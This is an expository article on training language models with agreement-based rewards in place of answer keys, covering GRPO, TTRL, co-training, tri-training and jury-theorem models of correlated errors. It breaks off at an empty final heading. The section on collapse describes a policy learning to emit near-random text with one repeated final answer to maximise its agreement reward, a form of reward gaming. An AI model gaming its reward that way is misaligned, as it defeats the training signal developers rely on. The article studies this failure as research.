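# Rewarding a language model for agreeing with other models

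## How agreement between models becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after the initial training on text by giving the model problems, scoring its answers and updating its parameters. The scoring normally needs an answer key. Agreement-based training instead rewards an answer when it matches the answers of other models, so developers don't need to know the correct answer.

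The model being trained is called the *policy*. It earns an *agreement reward* of 1 when its answer matches a *reference model*'s answer, and 0 otherwise. The reference model can be a different model, a separately trained copy of the policy, or another instance of the policy with a different prompt. Because a problem usually has one right final answer and many wrong ones, agreement between models that work separately is some evidence that their answer is correct. However, the policy earns the same reward when both models give the same wrong answer because they share a misconception.

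### Training with an answer key

Researchers call the version with an answer key *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In each step, the policy writes several complete solutions to a problem, called *rollouts*, which are sampled at random so that they differ. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout, compares it with the stored answer and assigns 1 or 0. The score applies to the whole rollout, so it doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. The update then makes the better-scoring rollouts more probable.

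Answer keys are expensive to write, and many fields have none. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) adds that they become scarcer as models approach the limit of what people can reliably evaluate, and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that superhuman performance will require training on questions whose answers no human knows. The shortage is less pressing in mathematics. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on only eight problems with known answers gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 competition-style problems, before the training reward levelled off. Larger training sets added little for that model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 10.8 points from eight problems and needed 512 or more to generalise well. The case for training without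 a key is therefore strongest in fields that have none. But nearly all the experiments use mathematics, where researchers can check the outcome, and open models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Most of this work uses an update rule called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy problem almost every rollout earns it. Older algorithms train a second network to predict how well the policy will do on a problem and credit each rollout with the difference. GRPO dispenses with that network and compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. For K rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_K, the advantage of rollout i, in the form that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives, is

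Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ, with μ = (1/K) Σ rⱼ and σ = √[(1/K) Σ (rⱼ − μ)²].

Here μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. The update raises the probability of the rollout's tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

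Dividing by σ amplifies rare rewards, which matters when rewards are noisy. If exactly one rollout in a group of K earns a reward, its advantage is √(K−1), or about 1.7 for a group of 4 and 7.9 for a group of 64. The update therefore strongly reinforces a lone match, whether or not the target it matched was correct.

### Rewarding a model's own majority answer

The simplest replacement for an answer key is the policy itself. When a model attempts a problem many times, its most common answer is right more often than a single attempt, and returning that answer is called *self-consistency*. Models also tend to be more accurate when their samples agree more. *Wisdom of the Crowd* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between agreement and accuracy on MATH-500, for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from four developers. Early methods used the majority answer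 to select solutions for further training, either once or for a few rounds.

*TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement as a reward in a continuing training loop. The policy samples 64 responses to a problem, and the most frequent answer becomes the *pseudo-label*, which training treats as correct. Each response gets a *self-consistency reward* of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if not, and GRPO trains on 32 of the 64 responses. The policy trains on the test questions themselves, without the correct answers. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500 and from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent.

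Surprisingly, this works on AIME, where the pseudo-label was right for only 37 per cent of problems at the start of training. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call a "Lucky Hit". The policy's wrong answers were scattered, with the most frequent one making up just 16.6 per cent of the total, so a wrong pseudo-label matched few rollouts and the other wrong answers still correctly received 0. Across all rollouts, 92 per cent of the rewards matched what an answer key would have given. A self-consistency reward can therefore work despite many wrong labels, provided that the policy's mistakes stay scattered.

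### Collapse

Training on a self-consistency reward discourages that scatter, because it rewards the policy for giving the same answer every time. In *collapse*, training makes a model's answers uniform and confident while its accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B under a reward rule like TTRL's. When they trained the model on 17,398 competition problems, its accuracy on separate tests at first rose as fast as it did in training with an answer key, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell. The training reward jumped as accuracy began to fall. The collapsed model produced near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earns the maximum reward because the answers all agree.

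A milder version affects each problem separately. According to a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), a majority reward pushes the probability of the policy's most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong. *PowerFlow* (2026) contains a similar theorem for repeated rounds of voting, but it covers only average rewards and leaves out the randomness of sampling.

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, call the resulting feedback loop the "consensus trap". They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with TTRL on the MATH training set. The share of correct rewards fell from about 95 to about 80 per cent, while the share of correct pseudo-labels stayed near 70. When wrong answers were scattered, few matched a wrong pseudo-label, but as the answers became less varied, more of them did and were rewarded. Discarding problems with weak majorities helped only at first, since after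 enough training most majorities are strong. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines from majority voting in three Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. *On the Evolution of Language Models without Labels* reports that the loss of variety also lowers the chance that any of several attempts is right.

Collapse usually happens late in training, so a developer can stop before it. Shafayat and colleagues suggest monitoring a small validation set, which still requires some known answers. Pan and colleagues trained the policy to check its solutions as well as produce them, which kept over 90 per cent of rewards correct. Agreement rewards are meant to prevent collapse differently, by taking the target from outside the policy.

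### The agreement reward, with an example

Let a₁ to a_K be the final answers of the policy's rollouts on one problem, and let t be the target. The reward for rollout k is

rₖ = 1 if aₖ ≡ t, and 0 otherwise,

where ≡ means "counts as the same answer". With a key, t is the stored answer. With a self-consistency reward, t is the most frequent of a₁ to a_K. With an agreement reward, t comes from one or more reference models, either as a single answer or as the majority of several samples. GRPO works identically in all three cases.

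Suppose the policy answers 12, 12, 12 and 15, and the correct answer is 15. If the target is the majority answer among the policy's own samples, it is 12, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each 12 therefore has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433, or about +0.58, and the 15 has an advantage of −0.75 / 0.433, or about −1.73. Other targets change the outcome as follows.

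| Source of the target | Target | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own vote | 12 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| Reference answering 15 | 15 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| Reference answering 12 | 12 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| Reference answering 20 | 20 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The policy's own vote gets all four rewards wrong here. A reference that answers 15 reverses the sign of every reward, which has the same effect as using the answer key. A reference that answers 12 makes the same mistake as the policy, so the rewards stay wrong. If the reference answers 20, no rollout matches it, so all rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the problem. This reference is also wrong but does no harm, so the *error correlation* between two models (how far they tend to be wrong on the same problems) matters as well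 as their accuracy.

Rewarding agreement with a reference model also can't teach the policy an answer it never produces. If all four rollouts had answered 12 and the reference had answered 15, all four rewards would have been zero and the policy would not have been updated. GRPO with an answer key has the same limit.

The example treats one problem in isolation, but real training combines many problems in each update. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that with a batch of 64 or more problems, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the policy's output on that problem. The other problems in the batch supply the rest, because all of them update the same parameters. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, yet the combined update from majority rewards raised the expected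 true reward on 82 per cent of them. The updates from wrong votes mostly pointed in unrelated directions and cancelled out. The combined update kept its direction when Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30 per cent of correct rewards at random, but it was ruined when they flipped the same share systematically, marking down the longest correct solutions and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones.

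This is good evidence that a wrong vote does less harm than the 12/15 example suggests, but it has limits. It comes from mathematics and five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The comparison had to leave out problems on which every rollout was wrong. On those problems, an answer key gives no training signal, but a majority vote often still does. Training with a key also gave better final results. If the account is right, an outside reference should help most where the policy's mistakes follow a pattern that the reference does not share.

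### Choices in building the reward

The first decision is whose samples count towards the target. In a *pooled vote*, the policy's own samples count along with the other models' samples. Yuan and colleagues pool four models from different developers and weight each model's votes by its self-consistency SCₙ, the share of its samples that give its most common answer. The pseudo-label is the answer a with the largest value of Σₙ Σₖ SCₙ · 1[a = oₙₖ], where oₙₖ is the k-th answer of model n. In a *peer vote*, which Yang and colleagues use, only another model's samples count. With three or more models, they arrange the models in a ring, and each model takes its target from one neighbour.

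The two rules can disagree. Suppose a reference samples 15, 15, 12 and 9 on the problem above. The peer vote selects 15, but the pooled vote selects 12, by four votes to three. Weighting by self-consistency changes the totals to 2.75 and 1.75. This increases the relative lead of 12 because the policy, with three matching answers out of four, is more self-consistent than the reference. A confidently wrong policy can therefore decide a pooled vote. A peer vote prevents this, but it discards the policy's answers even when the policy is the better model.

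A developer must also decide whether the references keep learning. A *frozen reference* stays fixed while the policy trains, so its labels cannot drift with the policy's errors, but they also cannot improve. References trained jointly with the policy can improve, but this requires training several models, and they may come to share each other's mistakes. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, faced a related problem in a method where a copy of the policy guides its training word by word. They froze the copy because a teacher that shared the live policy's parameters degenerated with it.

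References can come from another *model family*, with a different developer, architecture and pretraining data. They can also come from separate checkpoints, which are saved versions or separately trained copies within one family, or from the same model given a different prompt, such as a rephrased question. A model from another family costs more to run, but its mistakes can differ most from those of the model being trained. Changing the prompt costs little but leaves the parameters the same.

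A graded reward could give each rollout the share of the reference's samples that match it. If the samples are 15, 15, 12 and 9, policy answers of 12, 12, 12 and 15 would get 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. After GRPO's normalisation, these give exactly the same advantages as the 0-or-1 reward, −0.58 for each 12 and +1.73 for the 15, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread removes the scale. When at least one rollout matches the reference's most common answer, and no other answer ties with it, grading changes the update only if the group contains at least three different reward values. When no rollout matches it, grading can produce an update where the 0-or-1 reward gives none. Policy answers of 12, 12, 20 and 20 would get 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, which become advantages of +1 for each 12 and −1 for each 20, although both answers are wrong. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026), which bases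 rewards on how well a rollout's answer and reasoning fit with the rest of the group, gives less weight to questions with a weak consensus by scaling the training loss, because normalisation would cancel any scaling of the rewards.

### Deciding when two answers match

Every version needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. In mathematics, comparing text is too strict because it would treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, so Mehrish and Vascon test whether two expressions have the same mathematical value (symbolic equivalence). Shafayat and colleagues exclude rollouts with no readable answer from the vote, and drop the problem if no rollouts remain.

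For multiple-choice questions, a program compares the option letters, as Gkountouras and colleagues do. This is simple, but a question with four options has only three wrong answers, so models agree by chance far more often than on a problem with an open numerical answer. Multiple-choice questions therefore mostly lack the scatter of wrong answers that protects TTRL on hard mathematics.

Two programs can do the same thing with quite different code, so the natural test of whether they do is to run both on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The result depends on the inputs chosen, since two programs may match on ordinary cases and differ on an empty list.

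Agreement is harder to measure in free text, because two explanations can agree without sharing a sentence, or contradict each other while differing only by a "not". Another language model has to judge whether they agree, and its errors affect the reward. Answers can also agree to different degrees. Answer A may be close to B, and B to C, while A and C plainly differ, so it is unclear which answers belong to the majority. Rewarding agreement also favours vague answers, because they are compatible with more of the others.

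## Co-training and tri-training: classifiers that label data for one another

Researchers trained models on each other's answers long before large language models existed. The early systems were *classifiers*, programs that sort examples into a short list of categories, such as "course page" and "not a course page". Two classifiers agree when they choose the same category, so there is no need to match free-text answers. The developer typically has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, a setting called *semi-supervised learning*.

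### Two views of the same example

Blum and Mitchell (1998) introduced co-training in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*. Their task was to find course home pages on the websites of university computer science departments. Labelling pages by hand takes effort, but a web crawler can easily collect unlabelled ones. The words on a page and the words in links to it from other pages give two separate descriptions, or *views*, of the page. Co-training assumes that either view alone would be enough to classify the page, given sufficient labelled data.

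The loop works as follows.

1. Start with 12 labelled pages (three course pages and nine others) and draw a pool of 75 unlabelled pages at random.
2. Train one classifier on the page words of the labelled set and another on the link words. Both use naive Bayes, a simple method that estimates how strongly each word points to a category.
3. Let each classifier pick from the pool the one page it most confidently labels a course page and the three it most confidently labels as something else.
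4. Add these pages to the labelled set with their new labels, refill the pool with eight random pages, and repeat for 30 rounds.

Blum and Mitchell ran this on 1,051 pages from four universities, holding back 263 for testing and averaging over five random splits. The error rates, in per cent, were:

| Classifier | Trained on 12 labelled pages | After co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Page words | 12.9 | 6.2 |
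| Link words | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| Both combined | 11.1 | 5.0 |

A classifier that always answered "not a course page" would have an error rate of 22 per cent. The link classifier gained little, perhaps because links contain few words. The experiment covers one dataset and one category. It doesn't include a comparison with a classifier that labels pages only for itself, so it can't show how much of the gain came from having a second view.

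The paper's theorem covers an idealised case. It assumes that the two views are independent given the true category, so once you know a page is a course page, knowing its own words doesn't help you predict the words in its links. It also assumes that the learning method for the second view can cope with random errors in its labels. Under these assumptions, any classifier on the first view that is slightly better than chance can be used to train a classifier on the second view to arbitrarily high accuracy, using only unlabelled data.

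The proof treats the weak classifier's answers as noisy labels for the other view. Suppose half of all pages are course pages, and a rule based on page words flags 20 per cent of pages, of which 70 per cent really are course pages. The rule then misses 72 per cent of course pages and wrongly flags 12 per cent of the others. These mistakes are frequent, but independence makes them random with respect to the link words, so they average out over many pages. Learning is possible as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1, and here they add up to 0.84.

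This argument fails when the rule's errors are not independent of the features the second classifier uses. If the rule wrongly labels seminar pages as course pages, and links to seminar pages also share typical words, the second classifier learns the same mistake. More unlabelled data reinforces the error. Systematic reward errors did similar damage in Wilson and colleagues' experiments.

Blum and Mitchell themselves had doubts about the independence condition. They call it somewhat plausible for web pages, because different people write a page and the links to it, but they withdraw most of this claim in a footnote. Under full independence, only four labellings of the pages are consistent across both views: the true one, its exact reverse, and the two that put every page in the same category. The condition is so strong that the unlabelled data alone almost determine the correct labelling.

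### Disagreement as a measure of error

If two classifiers use independent views, their rate of disagreement also limits how often they can be wrong. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved a bound of this kind for classifiers that may decline to answer. Take the examples that the second classifier puts in some category and on which the first gives an answer, and let D be the share on which the first chooses a different category. Leaving out a correction for sampling error, the first classifier's error on that category is at most

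D / (1 − 2D),

provided that D is below one half. Disagreement of 10 per cent therefore guarantees an error of no more than 12.5 per cent, and nobody has to label an example to measure it.

The intuition is that the two views have only the true category in common, so if classifiers that see different views usually agree, they must both be detecting it. Agreement can't show which category is which, because two classifiers that both swap "course page" and "not a course page" agree perfectly. A small labelled sample is used to match the categories to their names.

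The guarantee disappears when the classifiers' errors are dependent. For two categories, Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, write the disagreement between independent classifiers with error rates ε₁ and ε₂ as

d = ε₁(1 − ε₂) + ε₂(1 − ε₁).

If two classifiers err independently and their error rates, ε₁ and ε₂, are both below one half, their disagreement rate d is at least as large as either error rate, so low disagreement implies low error. Without independence, d can lie anywhere between |ε₁ − ε₂| and ε₁ + ε₂. Two classifiers that are each wrong 30 per cent of the time can agree on every example, and the bound would then wrongly imply that neither makes errors.

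Intermediate cases are misleading too. If both classifiers have error rate ε and their errors have correlation ρ, they disagree on a fraction 2ε(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) of examples. The table shows the case where each is wrong on 10 per cent of examples.

| Error correlation | Disagreement | Error inferred by assuming independence | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 10% | 1.2% |
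| 0.5 | 9% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

As the correlation rises, the classifiers appear more accurate while the answers they agree on get worse. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption is at best approximately true in practice. They suggest relaxing it so that the views can share a limited amount of extra information.

### Two learners on a single view

Most problems lack two natural views, but training two different learning algorithms on the same data also works. *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2007) explains this by showing that the classifiers need to differ, whatever the source of the difference.

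Suppose one classifier labels u new examples for another that started with l labelled ones. Let a be the upper limit on the labeller's error, b the limit on the learner's, and d the disagreement between the labeller and the retrained learner. The learner's new limit is

b + (u/l)(a − d), or 0 if that is negative.

The learner's limit therefore improves when d, the share of examples on which the two classifiers disagree, is greater than a, the largest share the labeller can get wrong. With two categories, exactly one classifier is wrong whenever they disagree. The labeller can account for at most a of the disagreements, so the learner must be wrong in the rest, and the labeller can correct those mistakes.

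Their experiments allow a rough check. They trained a support vector machine and a naive Bayes classifier on the same features of a chess endgame dataset, let them label examples for each other for 50 rounds, and averaged the results over 20 runs. All figures are percentages, measured before and after the 50 rounds.

| Labelled examples at the start | Support vector machine error | Naive Bayes error | Disagreement |
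|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 13.7 → 13.4 | 22.0 → 16.4 | 17.5 → 9.6 |
| 100 | 9.6 → 9.7 | 18.6 → 13.6 | 17.8 → 7.9 |
| 130 | 8.7 → 9.0 | 18.2 → 12.8 | 17.2 → 7.9 |

The initial disagreement exceeded the support vector machine's error but not the naive Bayes classifier's. As the formula predicts, the weaker classifier learned from the stronger one, which gained almost nothing. But classifiers can improve without meeting this condition. On a dataset of mushrooms, both classifiers' errors fell by 3 to 4 percentage points from about 17 per cent, although they initially disagreed on only 6 per cent of examples.

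The theorem is also weaker than it looks, because two of its requirements conflict. One requires l × b to be below a quantity that reaches only about 3.5 even when the labeller is expected to make 160 mistakes. The other, which ensures that the initial labelled set is large enough, requires l × b to be at least ln(|H|/δ), where |H| is the number of candidate classifiers and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Even with only two candidates and δ at 5 per cent, that minimum is 3.7. The 2017 paper avoids this conflict with a different bound, which requires more disagreement. If two classifiers are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, they must initially disagree on at least 15 per cent of cases. They disagree on 18 per cent if their errors are independent, but on too few if the correlation between their errors is above about 0.17.

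Both papers also explain why the gains stop. Each round of labelling makes the classifiers more alike, as the falling disagreement in the chess experiment shows, so they can correct fewer of each other's errors. When the new labels far outnumber the original ones, the learner becomes nearly identical to its labeller. Wang and Zhou's 2017 paper describes the end state as *self-training*, where a classifier learns from its own labels, and warns that further rounds can reduce accuracy. The procedure in the 2007 paper stops when disagreement changes by less than 0.001 over three consecutive rounds, a rule that needs no extra labels.

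Early work on language tasks found the same limit. In *Limitations of co-training for natural language learning from large datasets*, Pierce and Cardie (2001) tested co-training on finding simple noun phrases in text. It closed 36 per cent of the gap in error to a classifier trained on fully labelled data, but then the declining quality of the automatic labels prevented further progress.

Co-training methods also differ in how the classifiers share labels. In Blum and Mitchell's loop, both classifiers' labels go into one set, so each trains partly on its own answers, much like a policy whose own answers count in a pooled vote. In the version that Wang and Zhou analyse, each classifier trains only on the original labels and the other's labels, as in a peer vote. They prefer this version in their 2017 paper because it lowers the risk that a classifier overfits to its own mistakes.

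### Tri-training and its test for new labels

Co-training requires a way to choose which new labels to trust, and a classifier's confidence can be unreliable. *Tri-training* (Zhou and Li, 2005) avoids measuring confidence by adding a third classifier. When two classifiers agree on the label for an unlabelled example, the third trains on the example with that label.

The three classifiers can use the same learning algorithm and the same features. They differ because each one starts from its own *bootstrap sample*, a random draw with replacement from the labelled set. In each round, every classifier retrains on the original labelled set plus the examples whose labels the other two agree on. Those examples return to the unlabelled pool after the round, so a bad label isn't permanent. Training ends when no classifier changes, and the final answer is a majority vote. The *Tri-Training* paper acknowledges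 that the method would reduce to self-training if the three classifiers were identical.

Two classifiers can agree on a wrong label, so tri-training tests each batch before using it. Let eₜ be the estimated error rate of the labelling pair when they agree in round t, and nₜ the number of examples they label. Yuan and Wen (2021), in *A new semi-supervised inductive transfer learning framework*, which builds on tri-training, give the condition as

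0 < eₜ / eₜ₋₁ < nₜ₋₁ / nₜ < 1.

From one round to the next, the pair's error rate eₜ must fall, the number of new labels nₜ must rise, and the expected number of wrong labels, eₜnₜ, must fall. If the pair has labelled too many examples to meet the last condition, the algorithm keeps a random subset of eₜ₋₁nₜ₋₁/eₜ − 1 examples, rounded up.

The reasoning comes from a result by Angluin and Laird on learning from noisy labels. If a share η of m examples have wrong labels, the upper bound on a learner's error shrinks as m(1 − 2η)² grows. This quantity acts as an equivalent number of clean examples.

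Suppose there are 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. In the previous round, the pair supplied 100 labels with an estimated error rate of 20 per cent, so about 20 were wrong. The next round goes as follows.

1. The pair agrees on 80 of the 100 labelled examples and is wrong on 8 of those, so the new error estimate is 8/80, or 10 per cent.
2. The pair agrees on 700 unlabelled examples. About 70 of these labels would be wrong, which is more than 20, so the batch fails the test.
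3. The algorithm keeps a random 199 of them, since 20/0.10 − 1 = 199. The expected number of wrong labels is now 19.9, and the batch passes.
4. The third classifier retrains on 299 examples, of which about 6.7 per cent have wrong labels.

The equivalent number of clean examples rises from 128 in the previous round to about 225. Using all 700 labels would have raised it to about 545, so the test is conservative and discards useful labels. The test guarantees an improvement only if the error estimates are right.

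Tri-training's weak point is that it estimates the pair's error on the labelled examples the classifiers were trained on, which tends to make the estimate too low. If the pair were really wrong on 30 per cent of the unlabelled examples it agreed on, about 60 of the 199 labels would be wrong. The equivalent number of clean examples would then be 108, fewer than in the previous round. Still, the labelled set lets tri-training estimate how often two classifiers agree on a wrong answer, which it couldn't do from agreement alone.

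### Neural networks that teach each other

*Deep Mutual Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea throughout the training of neural networks. It trains two or more image classifiers side by side on labelled data. Each network's loss has one term for the correct label and another that penalises it for giving different probabilities from the others. The second term measures degrees of agreement, because it compares all the probabilities instead of just the top answers. The networks did better when trained together than alone, and a group of small networks could outperform one trained to imitate a larger, fixed teacher. But every network also trained on correct labels, which limited how far the group could drift towards a shared mistake.

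*Diverse Cotraining Makes Strong Semi-Supervised Segmentor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies co-training with far fewer labels. Two image segmentation networks, which assign a category to every pixel, supply labels for each other on unlabelled images. Li and colleagues derive a bound that gives a weaker guarantee on new images when the two networks' predictions are more similar. They also argue that closely coupled networks become alike and then reinforce each other's errors. To counter this, they give the networks different forms of the input, different random distortions of the images, and different architectures. The resulting gains on standard tests support the case for diversity, but they don't show that the networks' errors became independent.

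### What carries over to language models

In co-training, the small labelled set gives each classifier a better-than-chance start. Pretraining does this for language models, which can solve many problems before agreement training begins. But the labelled set also stays in the training data for every round, and tri-training uses it to estimate shared errors. Pretraining doesn't replace either of these uses. A policy trained only on an agreement reward has no correct answers to keep it from drifting, and a batch test like tri-training's would need a separate set of problems with known answers.

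With only two categories, two classifiers that are both wrong must agree. The theory of co-training therefore fits true-or-false questions exactly but understates the value of agreement on open numerical problems, where two wrong answers can differ. Unlike an agreement reward, co-training can also teach a model an answer it would never have chosen itself.

The requirement that models differ also applies to language models, including when several are trained together and each supplies targets for another. Language models are in the single-view situation because each one reads the whole problem, rather than one reading a page's words and another its links. Any difference therefore has to come from the models or their prompts, and even models from different families learn from much of the same public text. Because no two language models are independent by construction, a developer has to measure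 how correlated their errors are on problems with known answers.

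## Mathematical models of when agreement signals a correct answer

Co-training theory mostly concerns two classifiers choosing between a few categories. Developers can consult more than two language models, whose answers can take many values, so estimating how often a shared answer is right requires a different kind of theory. The oldest result of this kind is about juries.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

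The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It covers a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two premises:

- Every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half.
- Voters are right or wrong independently, so learning that one is right doesn't change the odds for another.

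Under these premises, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 1 as the group grows (through odd sizes, which avoid ties). For p = 0.7, it is 78 per cent with three voters, 84 with five and 90 with nine. With many voters, the share of correct votes settles near p, so when p is above one half, most votes are likely to be correct. If p is below one half, the chance falls towards 0 as the group grows. At p = 0.4, a majority of nine is right only 27 per cent of the time.

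A majority vote can be more accurate when the voters differ in accuracy. *More, better or different?* (2024) describes a theorem by Hoeffding on juries whose members are not equally accurate. Three jurors who are each right 70 per cent of the time reach the correct majority verdict 78 per cent of the time. If two jurors are always right and the third is right 10 per cent of the time, their average accuracy is still 70 per cent, but their majority is always right.

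The premise that voters are independent fails for language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters who don't influence one another can still share a cause. For example, jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses. If one juror is wrong, it is more likely that the evidence was misleading and that the others are wrong too. Similarly, two language models can solve a problem separately and still repeat the same error from web pages that both developers used for training.

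One repair is to assume that voters err independently only among problems of the same kind, where the shared causes are fixed. The theorem then holds only if every voter is right more than half the time on every kind of problem, including the misleading ones. Suppose some models are right 90 per cent of the time on three quarters of problems and 10 per cent of the time on the rest, and err independently within each group. Each model is right 70 per cent of the time overall. A majority of three is right 73.6 per cent of the time, and adding more voters cannot raise this above 75 per cent, because extra voters make a wrong majority more likely on the misleading quarter.

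### The effective number of voters

A simple formula shows how much correlation costs. Take n voters with accuracy p, and let ρ be the error correlation between each pair. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) starts from the variance of the number of correct votes, which is

n p(1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For independent voters the bracket equals 1. With correlation, the share of correct votes varies as much as it would in a smaller independent group, whose size is

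n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, three models are equivalent to 1.5 independent voters. As the number of models grows, the effective number of independent voters approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation it never exceeds two.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish and applies it to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible labels, on 1,000 items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models are worth about 2.2 votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. *The Ringelmann Effect* also gives a normal approximation for the majority's accuracy, Φ((p − ½) / √(p(1 − p)/n_eff)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Kohli's models had an average accuracy of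 67.5 per cent, so the approximation gives 71 per cent with 2.2 effective votes and 87 per cent with nine. The panel scored 72.0 per cent.

The formula assumes that all pairs of models are equally correlated. The correlations between Kohli's pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a calculation without that assumption gave nearly the same result, 2.16 votes. A bigger limitation for training is that the formula describes how much the vote varies, but an agreement reward depends on how often models are wrong together. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same label, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time; independent voters would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

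Even modest correlation between advisers makes unanimous errors much more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 this happens about once in 2,000, and with 0.5 about once in 66. These are correlations between hidden scores that determine whether each adviser is right, so the errors themselves would be somewhat less correlated.

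Models can all be wrong on an item without giving the same wrong answer. All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 items, but the counts imply that they chose the same wrong label on only 29 of them. On the other 22, their disagreement would have revealed a problem. A useful mathematical model of agreement therefore has to separate the probability that all the models are wrong from the probability that they all give the same wrong answer.

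### Liu's law

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, makes this separation for a panel of M language models that each answer a problem once. The law takes three numbers as inputs:

- a, the models' average accuracy;
- ρ, the average error correlation between pairs of models;
- s, the shared wrong answer rate, which is the probability that a model that errs gives the one wrong answer that other erring models also tend to give.

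For each problem, the model works as follows.

1. Draw p, the chance that any one model solves this problem, from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1. Its parameters are ak and (1 − a)k, with k = 1/ρ − 1, so its mean is a.
2. Each model is right with probability p, independently of the others.
3. A model that errs gives the shared wrong answer with probability s, and otherwise a wrong answer of its own.

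Correlation comes entirely from differences in difficulty between problems. When ρ is near 0, k is large and every problem is about equally hard. When ρ is near 1, k is near 0, and on nearly every problem, either all the models succeed or all fail.

The *shared-error floor* is the probability that all M models give the same wrong answer, which no agreement signal can detect. For this to happen, they must all err and all choose the shared wrong answer. Averaging over the difficulty gives

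Floor = sᴹ × ∏ [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j), with j running from 0 to M − 1.

If three models with a = 0.7 and s = 0.5 err independently, all three err with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. When they all err, they all choose the shared answer with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, so the floor is about 0.3 per cent. If ρ = 0.5, then k = 1 and the probability that all three err is (0.3/1) × (1.3/2) × (2.3/3), or about 0.15. Multiplying by 0.125 gives a floor of about 1.9 per cent. The table also includes the case where the models always err together.

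| Error correlation | All three wrong | Same wrong answer (floor) | All three right | Share of unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 0.3% | 34.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 1.9% | 53.6% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 3.8% | 70.0% | 5.1% |

As with the two classifiers in co-training, correlation makes agreement more common but less reliable. The shared wrong answer rate, s, matters just as much. True-or-false questions have only one wrong answer, so s = 1. The floor at ρ = 0.5 then rises from 1.9 to 15 per cent, and 22 per cent of unanimous answers are wrong.

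Many agreement rewards compare the policy with only one reference model, so M = 2. With ρ = 0.5 and the same a and s, both models are right on 59.5 per cent of problems and give the same wrong answer on 4.9 per cent, so about one match in 13 is wrong. If the errors were independent, it would be one in 23.

Liu also gives a formula for how often the panel's most common answer is correct. If C models are right and A models give the shared wrong answer, the formula counts the panel as correct whenever C ≥ 1 and A ≤ C. This counts ties as correct, which matters for small panels. For the three models above with ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 81.6 per cent. That figure includes problems where the three models give three different answers, one of them right. Settling those ties at random would lower it to 74.8 per cent.

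### How well the law fits

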